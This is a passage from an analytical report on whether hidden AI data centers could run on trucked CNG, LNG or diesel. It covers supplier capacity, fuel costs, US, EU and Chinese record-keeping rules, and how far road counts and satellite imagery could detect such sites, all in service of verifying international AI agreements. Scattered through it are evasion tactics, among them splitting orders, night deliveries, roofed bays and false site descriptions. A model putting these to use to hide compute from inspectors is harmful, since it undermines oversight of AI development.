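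This delay is weak evidence about how long a hidden site could last. Oracle doesn't appear to have been hiding the deliveries, national reporters had little reason to look for them, and no one was searching for undeclared compute in Utah. People living near the site may have noticed the trucks long before October 2026 and found them unremarkable. The delay does show that a fuel supplier can publicly describe a data center contract for months without making it obvious which company owns the data center.

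Certarus compresses and delivers gas, and it often works with a separate company that runs the generators. Stabilis's direct customer is a power company. A fuel supplier's invoice might therefore name a generator operator, and an investigator would need that operator's records to find out who was using the electricity.

### Hauled fuel outside AI

Companies hauled fuel to remote generators long before AI data centers needed it. Certarus grew by supplying CNG to replace diesel at oil and gas wells. These jobs are short, and the equipment moves from well to well, so they are only a partial guide to supplying one large site for years.

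Stabilis's earlier power contracts are closer to the data center cases. One called for up to 9.5 million gallons of LNG to generate about 23 MW of extra power for communities along the Gulf Coast through June 2025. With average gas engines, supplying a constant 23 MW would take nearly 60,000 gallons a day, or six trailer loads. At that rate, the full amount would last a little over five months. The generators were supporting the grid, so they may have run at lower power for longer.

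All of Stabilis's power customers together used about 27 MW on average in 2023. Average engines would have needed about 25.5 million gallons of LNG to produce that electricity, or seven trailers a day. The new data center contract is probably three or four times the size of that whole business. A contract for temporary power in a remote part of Louisiana brought in 19% of the company's revenue in 2025 and ended in the last quarter of that year. It was separate from the Gulf Coast contract, or possibly a later stage of it.

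Remote mines have handled much heavier traffic for short periods. In 2012, 55 loads a day reached the Diavik diamond mine by winter road, though not all of them were fuel. A 250 MW data center running on diesel would need about as many tankers a day. Deliveries would be easier on a paved road than over the frozen lakes on Diavik's route, but they would have to continue all year.

Some power stations burn trucked diesel on a far larger scale, but not continuously. South Africa's Ankerlig station, north of Cape Town, has more than 1,300 MW of diesel turbines and receives its fuel by road. Eskom, the national utility, built it to meet peaks in demand and also runs it when other power stations break down. Running at 1,300 MW for four hours would burn about 495,000 gallons, or 62 tanker loads, at the average efficiency of oil-fired turbines. If it ran that long every day, the station would use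 more than half as much diesel as a 500 MW data center powered by diesel engines of average efficiency.

Ankerlig can manage with irregular deliveries because it has large tanks and time to refill them between peaks. Oil-fired stations in New England likewise draw down their tanks for days or weeks in very cold weather, when homes need most of the region's gas, and then refill them by truck and barge. These stations are good evidence that a port or refinery region can load many tankers, but weaker evidence that an operator could keep 500 MW running day and night for a year, since a data center would have no quiet weeks to refill its tanks.

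### The largest continuous load on trucks

The next table compares the cases that have a known or estimated load. The last row shows what a 500 MW site would need.

| Case | Load | Fuel | Trailers a day at full load | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilis, Gulf Coast power | 23 MW | LNG | 6 | Until June 2025 |
| Certarus, unnamed data center | 50 MW | CNG | 20 to 23 | From about September 2025 |
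| Certarus, near Salt Lake City | 60 MW | CNG | 24 to 28 | From May 2026 |
| Stabilis, unnamed data center | Perhaps 70 to 110 MW | LNG | 19 to 28 | Early 2027 to early 2029 |
| Certarus, unnamed data center | 135 MW | CNG | 55 to 62 | Two and a half years from mid-2027 |
| Hypothetical site | 500 MW | CNG or LNG | 203 to 230 of CNG, or 130 of LNG | |

The best-documented case of a large, steady load running for months on trucked fuel is the 50 MW Certarus site. Its supplier reported uninterrupted deliveries the following summer. The 60 MW site near Salt Lake City is larger but has a shorter record. Both sites probably averaged less than their contracted load for at least part of the time, because the contracts include the testing period, when only some of the servers are running. Oracle's Utah site has the longest reported run, at more than a year, but no load figure is available to compare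 it with the other two.

A 500 MW site would be eight to ten times larger than either of these, and nearly four times larger than the largest contract announced so far. The lower half of the 50 to 500 MW range will be much better understood by 2029 if the two projects due in 2027 go ahead. There is little sign that anyone is preparing to supply 500 MW by truck. Commercial operators have no need to, because a site that large can justify the cost of a pipeline, and they use trucks only until the pipeline opens.

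There is also no example of an AI data center relying mainly on diesel or rail, although these are the most practical ways to supply 500 MW without a pipeline. In July 2026, an off-grid data center in Virginia ran on its backup diesel generators after its gas turbines failed, according to Axios. The failure lasted 24 hours, well within the two days of fuel that most data centers keep for emergencies.

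## Supply contracts, prices and the records they leave

The number of companies that could sell an operator enough fuel for 50 to 500 MW depends on the fuel. Only a handful could supply a 100 MW site with CNG or LNG. Many more could supply diesel, which costs about three times as much at late-2026 prices.

### Who can sell this much fuel

A CNG supplier needs compressors on a gas pipeline and a large fleet of trailers. Certarus has the industry's largest fleet of high-capacity trailers, according to its parent company, Superior Plus. VoltaGrid also hauls gas, and smaller companies such as Xpress Natural Gas supply factories that have no pipeline. At the ratio of trailers to megawatts in Certarus's 135 MW contract, a 100 MW site would need about 148 trailers, and no supplier is likely to have that many idle.

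Even Certarus has had to buy equipment to keep up. It ordered about $100 million of Hexagon Agility modules, with an option for up to $25 million more by 2028, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *No Pipeline?* (2026). If most of the order is for the 135 MW project's 200 trailers, each trailer costs about $500,000, and the fleet for a 100 MW site would cost about $74 million. To pay for this growth, Superior Plus raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $160 million to $230 million, MarketBeat reported. Superior Plus also told investors that it was putting money into Certarus's data center business that would previously have gone to share buybacks.

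A new customer would have to compete for trailers. Certarus has started delivering CNG to truck fleets from a new hub in Houston, and Superior Plus says volatile diesel prices are one reason more industries want delivered gas.

LNG suppliers are smaller still. Stabilis's two plants, in Texas and Louisiana, can make a total of about 130,000 gallons a day, half of what a 100 MW site burns. It will fill its $200 million data center contract with LNG from other companies' plants, and the customer will pay partly in advance, according to MarketBeat. Stabilis needs the advance payments, since it had only $10.2 million in cash and available credit when it reported its 2025 results. It sold about 22% fewer gallons in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, mainly because its contracts with a cruise line and a temporary power project were winding down. A rocket company at the Stennis Space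 Center in Mississippi has also signed for three years of supply, LNG Prime reported.

The United States produces plenty of LNG but ships almost all of it overseas. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast exports of 17 billion cubic feet a day for 2026, about 800 times what a 100 MW site needs. Few export terminals can load trucks, so a shortage of small plants and loading bays limits how much LNG trucks can deliver.

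Diesel wholesalers work on a much larger scale. Refineries send diesel by pipeline, barge or train to storage terminals, where road tankers load at a set of bays called the rack. A wholesaler buys at the rack and arranges delivery. A 100 MW site with average engines would use about 67 million gallons a year. Mansfield Energy delivers more than 3 billion gallons of fuel a year, so supplying the site would add about 2% to its sales.

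A 100 MW site would buy about as much diesel as nine large highway truck stops, which each sell roughly 20,000 gallons a day. A small distributor that sold 100 million gallons a year would grow by two-thirds if it took the order, and its managers, dispatchers and bank would all know why. An operator could avoid such a large increase at any one distributor by dividing the order among five, each sending four or five tankers a day.

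Diesel was also in short supply in 2026. In September, EIA expected US stocks of distillate, which includes diesel and heating oil, to fall below 100 million barrels and to stay below their five-year low through most of 2027. When supplies run short, terminals usually ration fuel based on each customer's past purchases. A site that had bought steadily for a year would keep its share, while a new one might struggle to get 23 tanker loads a day at any price.

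### Why national statistics would not show it

American transport used about 2.94 million barrels of distillate a day in 2025, about 75% of the national total, according to EIA's *Diesel fuel explained*. That puts the total at about 3.9 million barrels a day, which matches EIA's figure of 1.42 billion barrels of ultra-low-sulfur distillate used that year.

A 100 MW site burns 4,000 to 4,400 barrels a day, or about 0.1% of U.S. distillate demand, and a 500 MW site burns about 0.5%. EIA's weekly estimate of that demand often moves by more than 100,000 barrels a day from one week to the next, over four times what the 500 MW site burns. Harvests, cold weather and freight traffic all cause changes of this size.

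Gas is even less promising. The EIA forecast that American gas production would grow by 4.5 billion cubic feet a day in 2026, and a 100 MW site would use less than half a percent of that growth.

BC Hydro finds stolen electricity by comparing supply with meter readings. This method doesn't work for fuel, because nobody meters all the diesel that farmers, truckers and builders burn in a district. An investigator can add up what left a terminal, but has no independent total of legitimate use to subtract from it.

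Extra demand is easier to notice in a smaller area. If the 50 states used equal amounts of distillate, each would use about 78,000 barrels a day. A 100 MW site would add nearly 6% to an average state's demand, and a 500 MW site would add 28%. EIA collects monthly sales by state from the main suppliers, so an analyst might notice the larger site in a thinly populated state. However, a new mine or a busy year of oil drilling could have the same effect. In a country that used 50,000 barrels a day, a 500 MW site would raise consumption by more than 40%, and foreign exporters would have their own records of the extra cargoes.

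### What hauled fuel costs

The energy research firm East Daley Analytics told Bloomberg that trucked CNG costs about four times as much as gas at a major hub. Stan writes that the estimate covers labor, equipment and fuel for the trucks. The usual American benchmark is Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana, where EIA expected gas to average $3.43 per MMBtu in 2026. At four times that price, trucked CNG would cost $13.72 per MMBtu. An average gas engine needs 8.9 MMBtu to generate a megawatt-hour, so the fuel would cost about $122 per MWh, compared with $31 at the hub price.

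Drivers, trailers and compressors cost about the same whether gas is cheap or expensive, so the multiple of four changes with the price of gas. It is more useful to think of trucking as adding about $10 per MMBtu, and more on longer routes.

Certarus's 135 MW contract should bring in more than $300 million over two and a half years. The generators would produce 2.96 million MWh if they ran at full load for that time, so the contract is worth at least $101 per MWh. If they averaged 80% of full load, the price would be at least $127 per MWh.

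It is unclear whether that price includes the gas. Superior Plus calls the contract a natural gas supply agreement, which suggests the gas is included, but has published no price breakdown. If the gas is included, the customer pays about $11.40 per MMBtu with average engines, or 3.3 times EIA's Henry Hub price. If the customer buys the gas separately at the Henry Hub price, it pays about $14.80 in total, or 4.3 times that price. East Daley's estimate falls between the two, so it supports the general price level but doesn't show whether the gas is included.

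The average US retail price of diesel was $5.474 a gallon on November 30, 2026, up from $3.758 a year earlier (AgriNews, *Fuel gauge for week ending Nov. 30*, 2026). It had ranged from about $3.50 in January to $6.53 in September (Geman, *Average diesel prices are under $6 per gallon for the first time*, 2026). War in the Middle East had cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz, and refineries in Russia were also out of action.

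The table subtracts the roughly 60 cents of federal and state road tax included in retail prices, because a generator's owner doesn't have to pay it. A bulk buyer would probably also get a discount, so the diesel figures are somewhat high. All the figures are for average engines and leave out the cost of the generators.

| Fuel and price | Fuel cost per MWh | Fuel cost for 100 MW, per year |
|---|---|---|
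| Gas at Henry Hub, 2026 average | $31 | $27 million |
| CNG, Certarus's 135 MW contract at full load | $101, or $132 if gas is extra | $89 million to $116 million |
| CNG, at four times the hub price | $122 | $107 million |
| Diesel, January 2026 low | $222 | $194 million |
| Diesel, EIA's forecast for 2027 | $291 | $255 million |
| Diesel, November 30, 2026 | $373 | $327 million |
| Diesel, September 2026 peak | $454 | $397 million |

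New diesel engines would cut the diesel bills by about 9%. Fuel for a 100-day training run at 100 MW would cost $81 million to $90 million with diesel at the November 30 price, compared with about $29 million with trucked gas.

### Whether the price would deter anyone

Computing hardware costs much more than the fuel to run it. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a 1,000 MW data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. At that rate, the Nvidia equipment in a 100 MW site costs about $3.5 billion, or $875 million a year over four years of use.

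Trucked gas would add about 12% to that yearly cost, and diesel at the November price would add 37%. A company competing for customers would notice the added cost of diesel, but neither increase would probably deter an operator that had already decided to break an international agreement and buy several billion dollars' worth of chips to do it.

The comparison also explains why Oracle was willing to pay for trucks. Leaving 100 MW of new hardware idle for a day wastes about $2.4 million of its useful life, while a day's trucked gas costs less than $300,000. Waiting a month for a pipeline would therefore cost more than eight times as much as trucking in gas.

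Fuel would make up a larger share of costs for an operator using old chips. A 100 MW site can run 50,000 to 77,000 H100s. If the operator could buy them secondhand for $10,000 each, they would cost $500 million to $770 million, and spending on diesel would match that within about two and a half years. The operator would also get less computing from each gallon. Newer chips would reduce both fuel costs and truck traffic for the same amount of computing, but they would be harder to get under an agreement that tracked chip sales.

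### Records in the United States

American law creates many records of stored fuel, fuel sales and emissions. Legislators wrote these rules to collect taxes, prevent spills and protect firefighters, so the thresholds are low and unrelated to computing. A 50 MW site that kept two days' fuel would store about 184,000 gallons of diesel or 259,000 gallons of LNG.

| Record | Threshold | Who sees it | Does a 50 MW site cross it? |
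|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-tax return from the terminal | None: covers every load of diesel | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Yes for diesel, no for gas |
| Spill-prevention plan | More than 1,320 gallons of oil above ground, or 42,000 buried | Inspectors who visit the site | Yes for diesel |
| Oil-spill response plan | 1 million gallons of oil, plus a risk to water or wildlife or weak containment | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Only with 11 days' diesel or more |
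| Hazardous-chemical inventory | 10,000 pounds | State and local emergency planners, the fire department, and the public on request | Yes for any of the three fuels |
| Federal safety rules for LNG plants | No minimum size, but final consumers are exempt | PHMSA or a state agency | Normally no |
| Federal air operating permit | Usually 100 tons a year of one pollutant | State agency, EPA and the public | Yes for diesel; clean gas engines may need only a state permit |
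| Yearly generator and fuel reports | 1 MW, if connected to the grid | EIA, which publishes most of the data | No, if the site is off the grid |
| Major-customer disclosure | 10% of a listed supplier's revenue | Investors | Depends on the supplier |

The terminal return is the most detailed record of fuel sales. Each month, the terminal's operator tells the IRS how many gallons each truck took, which company owned the fuel, who hauled it and which state it was going to. A 50 MW site would account for about 4,200 such entries a year. But the return doesn't include the delivery address, and it names the final buyer only if the site's operator bought the fuel at the terminal. Tax law also limits which other agencies can see the return.

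Generator fuel is exempt from the federal highway tax if the terminal dyes it red, and the tax return lists dyed and undyed fuel separately. That would help an investigator, since highway trucks can't legally run on dyed fuel. An operator could instead buy undyed diesel and pay the tax, as a trucking company would. For a 100 MW site, the federal tax alone would add about $16 million a year, or about 5%, to the fuel bill.

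Gas creates no equivalent tax record, because the federal fuel tax on CNG and LNG applies only when they power vehicles. But the pipeline that feeds a compression hub may create a public record, because companies that run interstate pipelines must publish daily how much gas customers have scheduled at each delivery point. A hub serving a 100 MW site would draw about 21 million cubic feet a day, so a market analyst might notice it within weeks. The analyst would know where the gas left the pipeline but not where the trucks took it. A hub on a local utility's pipes wouldn't appear in this data.

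### Storage and safety rules

The storage thresholds are too low to avoid by dividing a site into smaller ones. A single tanker load of diesel, 8,000 gallons or about 57,000 pounds, is well above the limits for both the spill plan and the chemical inventory. One full TITAN 450 trailer holds about 20,000 pounds of gas, which is also above the inventory limit. The inventory rules exempt cargo in transit, but a trailer that is feeding generators is no longer in transit.

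Every year, the operator must send a chemical inventory form to emergency planners and the local fire department, who could act on it. The form names the fuel and gives its amount and location. A fire chief would want to know about a site storing a week's fuel for 100 MW, and might visit it.

The inventory form would help an investigator confirm that a site has fuel, but not that the site relies on it for everyday power, because the form records only the amount in storage. Ordinary data centers keep two days of diesel for power cuts and file the same form. A 100 MW site that refilled its tanks every day could report the same quantity as one that hadn't started its generators for months.

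Federal oversight of LNG plants is lighter than one might expect for such a hazardous fuel. PHMSA's safety rules apply to plants that are part of the gas pipeline system, and they exempt LNG facilities belonging to the final consumer. EPA's accident-prevention rules for flammable gases and the workplace rules for hazardous processes also exempt fuel that a site burns itself. State agencies and fire officials provide some of the missing oversight. In Texas, for example, the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, reviews plans for large LNG installations. So a private operator with a million gallons of LNG might deal mostly with officials in one state.

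### Air permits and generator reports

Air permits probably pose the greatest risk to a private evader. Diesel engines that just meet the federal standard for large new generators, 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh, would emit about 320 tons a year at 50 MW. That is more than three times the usual threshold for a federal operating permit, and above the 250 tons at which most new plants need a stricter permit before construction starts. Emergency generators without modern controls could emit about 3,000 tons a year.

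Gas engines with good catalysts can keep emissions below 100 tons at 50 MW, but they would still normally need a state permit. The applicant has to describe the engines, their fuel and their planned hours, and for large sources the agency must invite public comment. Anyone reading the file could work out the site's maximum load from the list of engines. The operator wouldn't have to explain in detail what the electricity was for, so it might be enough to describe the site as a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

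A permit for backup generators wouldn't cover daily use. Federal rules let the owner run emergency engines without limit during a real power cut, but for only about 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. A site that ran them every day would violate its permit in the first week.

A missing permit may not quickly lead to a shutdown, even at a well-known site that campaigners are watching. xAI started running gas turbines at its Memphis data center in 2024, and the county health department didn't issue a permit until July 2025. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment, which they said could run for up to a year without a permit.

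An off-grid data center doesn't have to file the reports that would be most useful to an investigator. Power plants of 1 MW or more must tell EIA what generators they have and how much fuel they burn, but only if they are connected to the grid. EPA's separate greenhouse gas reporting program has a threshold of 25,000 tonnes a year, and a 50 MW diesel site would emit more than 300,000. But in September 2025 EPA proposed ending the program for most industries.

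### Company accounts and trucking records

A listed company must tell investors when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, though it usually doesn't have to name the customer. The chance of disclosure depends on who sells the fuel. Stabilis had little choice but to announce its data center contract, since the expected $200 million over two years is more than the company normally earns in that time. A fuel distributor with $40 billion in yearly sales could supply 100 MW of diesel for less than 1% of its revenue and never mention it. Mansfield Energy and VoltaGrid are privately owned, so they don't have to publish accounts as listed companies do.

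An evader would do best to buy diesel from large or private wholesalers. Equipment makers can still reveal a plan to use gas. For example, Hexagon Agility published Certarus's trailer order because it mattered to Hexagon's shareholders.

Roadside truck inspections also leave public records. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Detailed Inspection Report* (2026) covers a 25-minute roadside walk-around check of a Certarus truck in North Dakota on December 30, 2025. The public page lists the carrier, the times, the state, and the license plates and identification numbers of the tractor and trailer, but not the truck's destination or the customer.

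One such inspection would reveal little, but a few hundred could show that a carrier had moved much of its fleet to a new area. A 100 MW diesel site would receive about 8,400 loads a year, so inspectors would probably stop some of its trucks. However, most tankers on a 100-mile route would look the same in the data as those serving gas stations.

The companies keep the best evidence themselves. Shippers must keep hazardous-cargo papers for two years and carriers for one. Carriers also keep records of drivers' hours for six months, and many of these include locations. A delivery ticket gives both the address and the number of gallons, which no government return combines. With a month of tickets for one address, an investigator could estimate the site's average load to within perhaps 20%. The investigator would need a legal order or a willing employee to get the tickets, and would already have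 to suspect the supplier.

### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union regulates large fuel stores under the Seveso III directive, which has two tiers. Operators in the lower tier must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. Those in the upper tier must also write a detailed safety report and help prepare emergency plans. The public can see basic information about sites in both tiers.

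| Fuel | Lower tier | Upper tier | Days of fuel at 50 MW, lower and upper | Days of fuel at 500 MW, lower and upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 2,500 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes | 8.5 and 85 | 0.8 and 8.5 |
| Natural gas, as LNG or CNG | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.02 and 0.09 |

A 50 MW diesel site with a week's reserve would stay just below the lower tier, while any gas site with a full day's fuel would reach the upper one. Six full TITAN 450 trailers are enough to reach the lower tier, and about 22 are enough to reach the upper. European rules would give an evader an even stronger reason to choose diesel than American rules do. They also give the operator of a mid-sized site a reason to keep small tanks and accept a greater risk of running out of fuel.

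China watches the vehicles more closely. Trucks carrying dangerous goods must have satellite trackers linked to official monitoring platforms, and the carrier must complete a waybill for each trip. Chinese officials could search this data for an address that received 20 or more tankers every day, so a private operator would find it hard to hide regular deliveries from the government. Foreign inspectors could use the data only if the government shared it.

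### Private operators and governments

A private evader in the United States has two options, both risky. It can file all the required paperwork truthfully but describe the site as something other than an AI data center. This might work for years, because none of the fuel and emissions forms require information about chips, but the paperwork would give inspectors a list of large, unexplained fuel users to check. Or it can file nothing. Then any fire inspection, spill or complaint about exhaust could expose an offense unrelated to AI, and agencies could fine the operator or shut down the generators without establishing what the computers were doing.

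Domestic authorities could narrow the search by looking for sites with large fuel inventories but no air permit for continuous running, or by asking the biggest distributors which new customers take more than ten loads a day. This would take legal powers and some months of work. The list would also include mines, asphalt plants and drilling camps, but it would probably be short enough for inspectors to visit every site.

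A government hiding its own site can remove most of these records. The US president can exempt federal facilities from the Clean Air Act for a year at a time if he finds that the country's paramount interest requires it. In 1995, after workers sued over the burning of toxic waste at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, President Clinton used a similar power in waste law to exempt the base from disclosing information about its waste. Later presidents renewed the exemption each year. In Europe, the Seveso directive excludes military sites.

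A government can also buy the fuel through its armed forces. The US military buys roughly 80 million barrels of fuel a year, so diesel for a 100 MW site would add about 2%. The military could buy it through existing contracts and have it delivered to an existing base, and the cost would be hard to notice in a very large budget. In countries where the state owns the oil company, there may be no independent supplier with investors to inform.

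Governments have less control over records held abroad. A government that imports its diesel can't alter the exporter's sales figures, and if it orders hundreds of gas trailers from a listed foreign manufacturer, the manufacturer may announce the order in a press release. A country with its own refineries and tank trucks avoids both problems. Fuel records are therefore most useful to treaty inspectors when a private party is evading the treaty in a country that is cooperating. If the government itself is evading it, inspectors would have to rely on their own observations or on information from people involved in the deliveries.

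## What can be seen from the road and from above

Even if a government withholds its fuel records, the site still needs fuel deliveries. A 100 MW site running on diesel receives about 23 tankers a day. Each tanker also has to leave, so tankers pass any house on the access road about 46 times a day. The host government controls only some of the people and instruments that might notice them.

| Observer | What it records | How often | Does it work without the host country's consent? |
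|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors and other drivers | Tankers, company names, noise | Every day | Yes, if people can safely talk to outsiders |
| Road traffic counters | Number of vehicles, and at some stations their size | Continuously | Only where the data is public |
| Weigh stations | Truck weights, and cargo papers if an officer asks | Continuously or in shifts | No |
| Vehicle-location data | Routes and stops of phones and trackers | Every few seconds or minutes | Sometimes, if a company sells it abroad |
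| Commercial satellites | Vehicles, buildings, tanks and sometimes heat | Daily in coarse images, on order in sharp ones | Yes |
| Intelligence agencies | Sharper images, intercepted messages, informants' reports | Mostly secret | Yes |

### Observers on the ground

Neighbors can count the trucks, and those who know the cargo codes can also tell what fuel a site is burning. American tankers display a four-digit number identifying their cargo, usually 1993 for diesel, 1971 for CNG and 1972 for LNG. Wasil and colleagues include local residents and contractors among the people who might report an undeclared data center, and suggest offering them rewards and ways to report anonymously. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

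Traffic counters cover main roads best. California publishes data from more than 40,000 counting stations on its freeways, most of which report every five minutes (Buthmann, Poucin and Anger, *Detecting Moving Vehicles on Sentinel-2 Imagery Using Semi-Automatic Labeling*, 2026). But traffic surveys often overlook heavy trucks on local roads (Wu, *New Insights from Satellite Data Show the Impact*, 2025), and the last few miles to a hidden site would probably be on such roads.

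Weigh stations could help show whether tankers are delivering fuel to a site or picking it up. A full diesel tanker weighs about 80,000 pounds and an empty one about 23,000. If tankers go toward a site full and come back empty, the site is using the fuel or storing it. Tankers arrive empty and leave full at a depot that supplies gas stations. However, most weigh stations are on major highways, where tankers for many customers mix.

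Vehicle-location data can show where individual trucks stop. *Living on the highway?*, by Grafe, Range and Gloria, lists studies that used GPS records from trucks in Canada and Shanghai and digital driving-time recorders in Japan. Such data rarely covers every vehicle, so it is a poor measure of total traffic. It could still reveal a fuel route, because the same few tankers make the same trip several times a day. In 2018, a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases. To avoid similar exposure, a government could ban phones and private trackers from its trucks.

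Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but they need access to the country's airspace, which Koopmanschap and Barten point out a hostile state can refuse. Flights can work very well where they are legal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that by April 2025, photographs from a plane had revealed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data center, more than twice the 15 that the company later got permission to keep.

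Intelligence agencies can combine these sources with informants and intercepted messages. Baker and colleagues say this may be possible without the other country's cooperation, but that its effectiveness is unclear and third parties would find the results hard to verify. An agency that finds a hidden site may also be reluctant to publish its evidence, because that could expose an informant.

### Tankers compared with ordinary traffic

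The Federal Highway Administration's guidelines for classifying roads give typical traffic of 15 to 400 vehicles a day on rural local roads, 1,100 to 6,300 on urban collector roads and 12,000 to 34,000 on rural interstates. The next table uses one example from each range: a quiet rural road with 200 vehicles a day, an industrial access road with 3,000 and a highway with 23,000. The assumed share of heavy trucks in traffic is 5% on the rural road and 20% on the other two. Each cell gives the increase in all traffic, then the increase in heavy trucks.

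| Deliveries a day | Tankers passing, both ways | Quiet rural road | Industrial access road | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20%, 400% | 1.3%, 7% | 0.2%, 0.9% |
| 50 | 100 | 50%, 1,000% | 3%, 17% | 0.4%, 2% |
| 200 | 400 | 200%, 4,000% | 13%, 67% | 1.7%, 9% |

Twenty deliveries a day would supply about 50 MW with CNG or nearly 100 MW with diesel. On the quiet road, residents used to ten heavy trucks a day would see fifty. If deliveries ran around the clock, a tanker would pass about every 36 minutes. Somebody would very likely notice, although they might assume the trucks were serving a mine or a drilling site.

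A 100 MW diesel site would add 46 tanker movements a day to the 600 heavy trucks on the industrial road. People are unlikely to notice the increase, but a counter that sorts vehicles by size might detect it. If the daily number of heavy trucks normally varies by about 10%, or 60 trucks, the increase would not stand out on any one day. Comparing one month's average with the next reduces the chance variation to about 15 trucks, so the increase would be visible unless seasonal changes hid it. However, a new warehouse could cause the same increase.

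On the highway, the same 10% variation is 460 trucks a day, or about 120 when comparing monthly averages. Forty-six extra trucks would be too few to notice, but 400 might be noticeable. Even 400 would be negligible in traffic across a whole state. California's freeway counters register roughly 400 million miles of driving a day, and 23 tankers making 200-mile round trips would add 4,600 miles, or about 0.001%.

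A careful operator would therefore choose a site just off a busy highway, in an area that already has heavy industry. A quiet rural site would be a worse choice, even though it has fewer neighbors, because each of them would see a much larger change.

### How many vehicles an image would show

A satellite image captures a single moment, so the chance of seeing a tanker depends on how long tankers stay:

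vehicles on site at any moment = arrivals per day × time each stays, in days

At a 100 MW diesel site, 23 tankers arrive each day. If each stays for an hour, or 1/24 of a day, there are 0.96 tankers on site on average. If they arrive at random times, the chance that an image shows at least one is:

chance = 1 − e^(−average number on site)

If an average of 0.96 tankers are in view at any time, an image taken at a random time has a 62% chance of showing at least one. For a set of ten such images, the chance that at least one shows a tanker is 1 − e^(−9.6), where e is about 2.718, or more than 99.9%. About six of the ten would show a tanker, and there is a 99% chance that at least three would. Seeing tankers in several images matters because a single tanker could be filling the tanks of an ordinary backup generator.

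CNG is much easier to see because the trailers stay connected while the generators empty them. With TITAN 510 trailers, the site gets 41 deliveries a day. If ten are connected at a time, each stays for about six hours.

| Fuel for 100 MW | Average number on site | Chance that one image shows a vehicle | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel, 30 minutes to unload | 0.5 | 38% | 99% |
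| Diesel, 1 hour to unload | 0.96 | 62% | More than 99.9% |
| CNG, one trailer feeding at a time | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| CNG, ten trailers feeding at once | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The CNG figures are 100% because the generators would stop if no trailer were connected. A two-day reserve would add about 80 parked trailers.

The diesel calculation assumes that satellites pass at random times, but most commercial imaging satellites pass at about the same local time each day. Planet Labs' PlanetScope satellites take their images between 9 and 11 in the morning, and ordinary cameras need daylight. An operator with two days of stored diesel could receive all its deliveries at night by building twice as many unloading bays. Ten daytime images would then show no tankers. A roof over the bays would also hide the tankers. Radar satellites can detect trucks in the dark but not under a metal roof.

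Watching the road would reveal less than watching the site. On a 100-mile route, about four of the site's tankers would be on the road at any moment, counting both directions. An image covering five kilometers of that road would have about an 11% chance of showing one, and it would look the same as a tanker bound for a gas station.

Rail deliveries can be very easy or fairly hard to catch, depending on the type of train. A 100 MW site supplied by ordinary freight trains would get 14 or 15 tank cars three times a week. The cars would usually wait for the next train to collect them, so almost any image would show some. A 100-car train would come only once every 16 days. With five pumps, crews could unload it in less than a day, so an image taken at a random time would have about a 6% chance of catching it. Ten such images would have a 48% chance of catching at least one delivery. The mile of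 siding the train needs would always be visible.

### Counting trucks and rail cars by satellite

These chances assume that whoever looks at the image recognizes the tanker. Searching a whole country would require software to recognize tankers, which it does poorly in published tests. The relevant measures are precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real vehicles that the software finds).

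*Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* (2025) tested a detector on images with 30-centimeter pixels, among the sharpest sold commercially. The detector found 369 of 1,177 trucks, a recall of 31%, and marked 758 other things as trucks, for a precision of 33%. It did about twice as well with cars. The researchers then ran it on two Pléiades Neo satellite images of central Pittsburgh, each covering about 20 square kilometers, which took about seven minutes per image.

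At a recall of 31%, the software would find a truck in 26% of random images of the 100 MW diesel site, instead of 62%. Ten images would still give it a 95% chance of finding at least one truck. False detections are the bigger problem, because a national search would produce huge numbers of them.

A further difficulty for a tanker detector is the shortage of labeled examples. The training images came from xView, a public collection in which people have labeled objects by type. The *xView* (2018) categories include tanker trucks, railway tank cars and storage tanks, which this search needs. But *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* (2018) points out that there are only 149 labeled tankers, compared with 3,653 box trucks that look very similar from above. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) criticizes xView's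 inconsistent railway labels and counts just 17 examples in its general category for railway vehicles.

These weaknesses come more from the training data than from the cameras. In a 30-centimeter image, a tanker is about 60 pixels long and 8 wide, enough for a trained analyst to recognize it in good light. A government with its own labeled images could probably build a much better detector than the one in the 2025 test.

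Coarser satellites cover more ground but can't reliably pick out a parked truck, so researchers use them to find moving vehicles. The sensor records blue, red and green light at slightly different moments, so a fast vehicle leaves a short colored streak. Adamiak, Grinblat and colleagues used this effect in *Deep Learning Enhanced Road Traffic Analysis* (2024) with PlanetScope images, which have pixels of about 3.7 meters and cover all the world's land daily. They trained and tested their model on 726 small images of roads, mostly German highways. It scored 0.53 for mean average precision, where 1 would mean finding and placing every vehicle correctly with no false detections.

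Buthmann and colleagues did the same with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose pixels are 10 meters wide. Their model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.53 out of 1. It works only for vehicles traveling faster than about 50 kilometers an hour, and the researchers limited it to motorways and other major roads. When they ran it on a year of images of California, the number of vehicles it counted rose and fell with the seasons and dropped at weekends, as did the numbers from the state's traffic counters. In one month, clouds over Los Angeles and other busy areas made the model's count misleadingly low.

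Both methods can follow broad trends in a country that publishes no traffic data. Neither can distinguish tankers from other vehicles, and both work best on large highways, where a fuel convoy would be the smallest share of traffic. They would be of little help in finding a 100 MW site.

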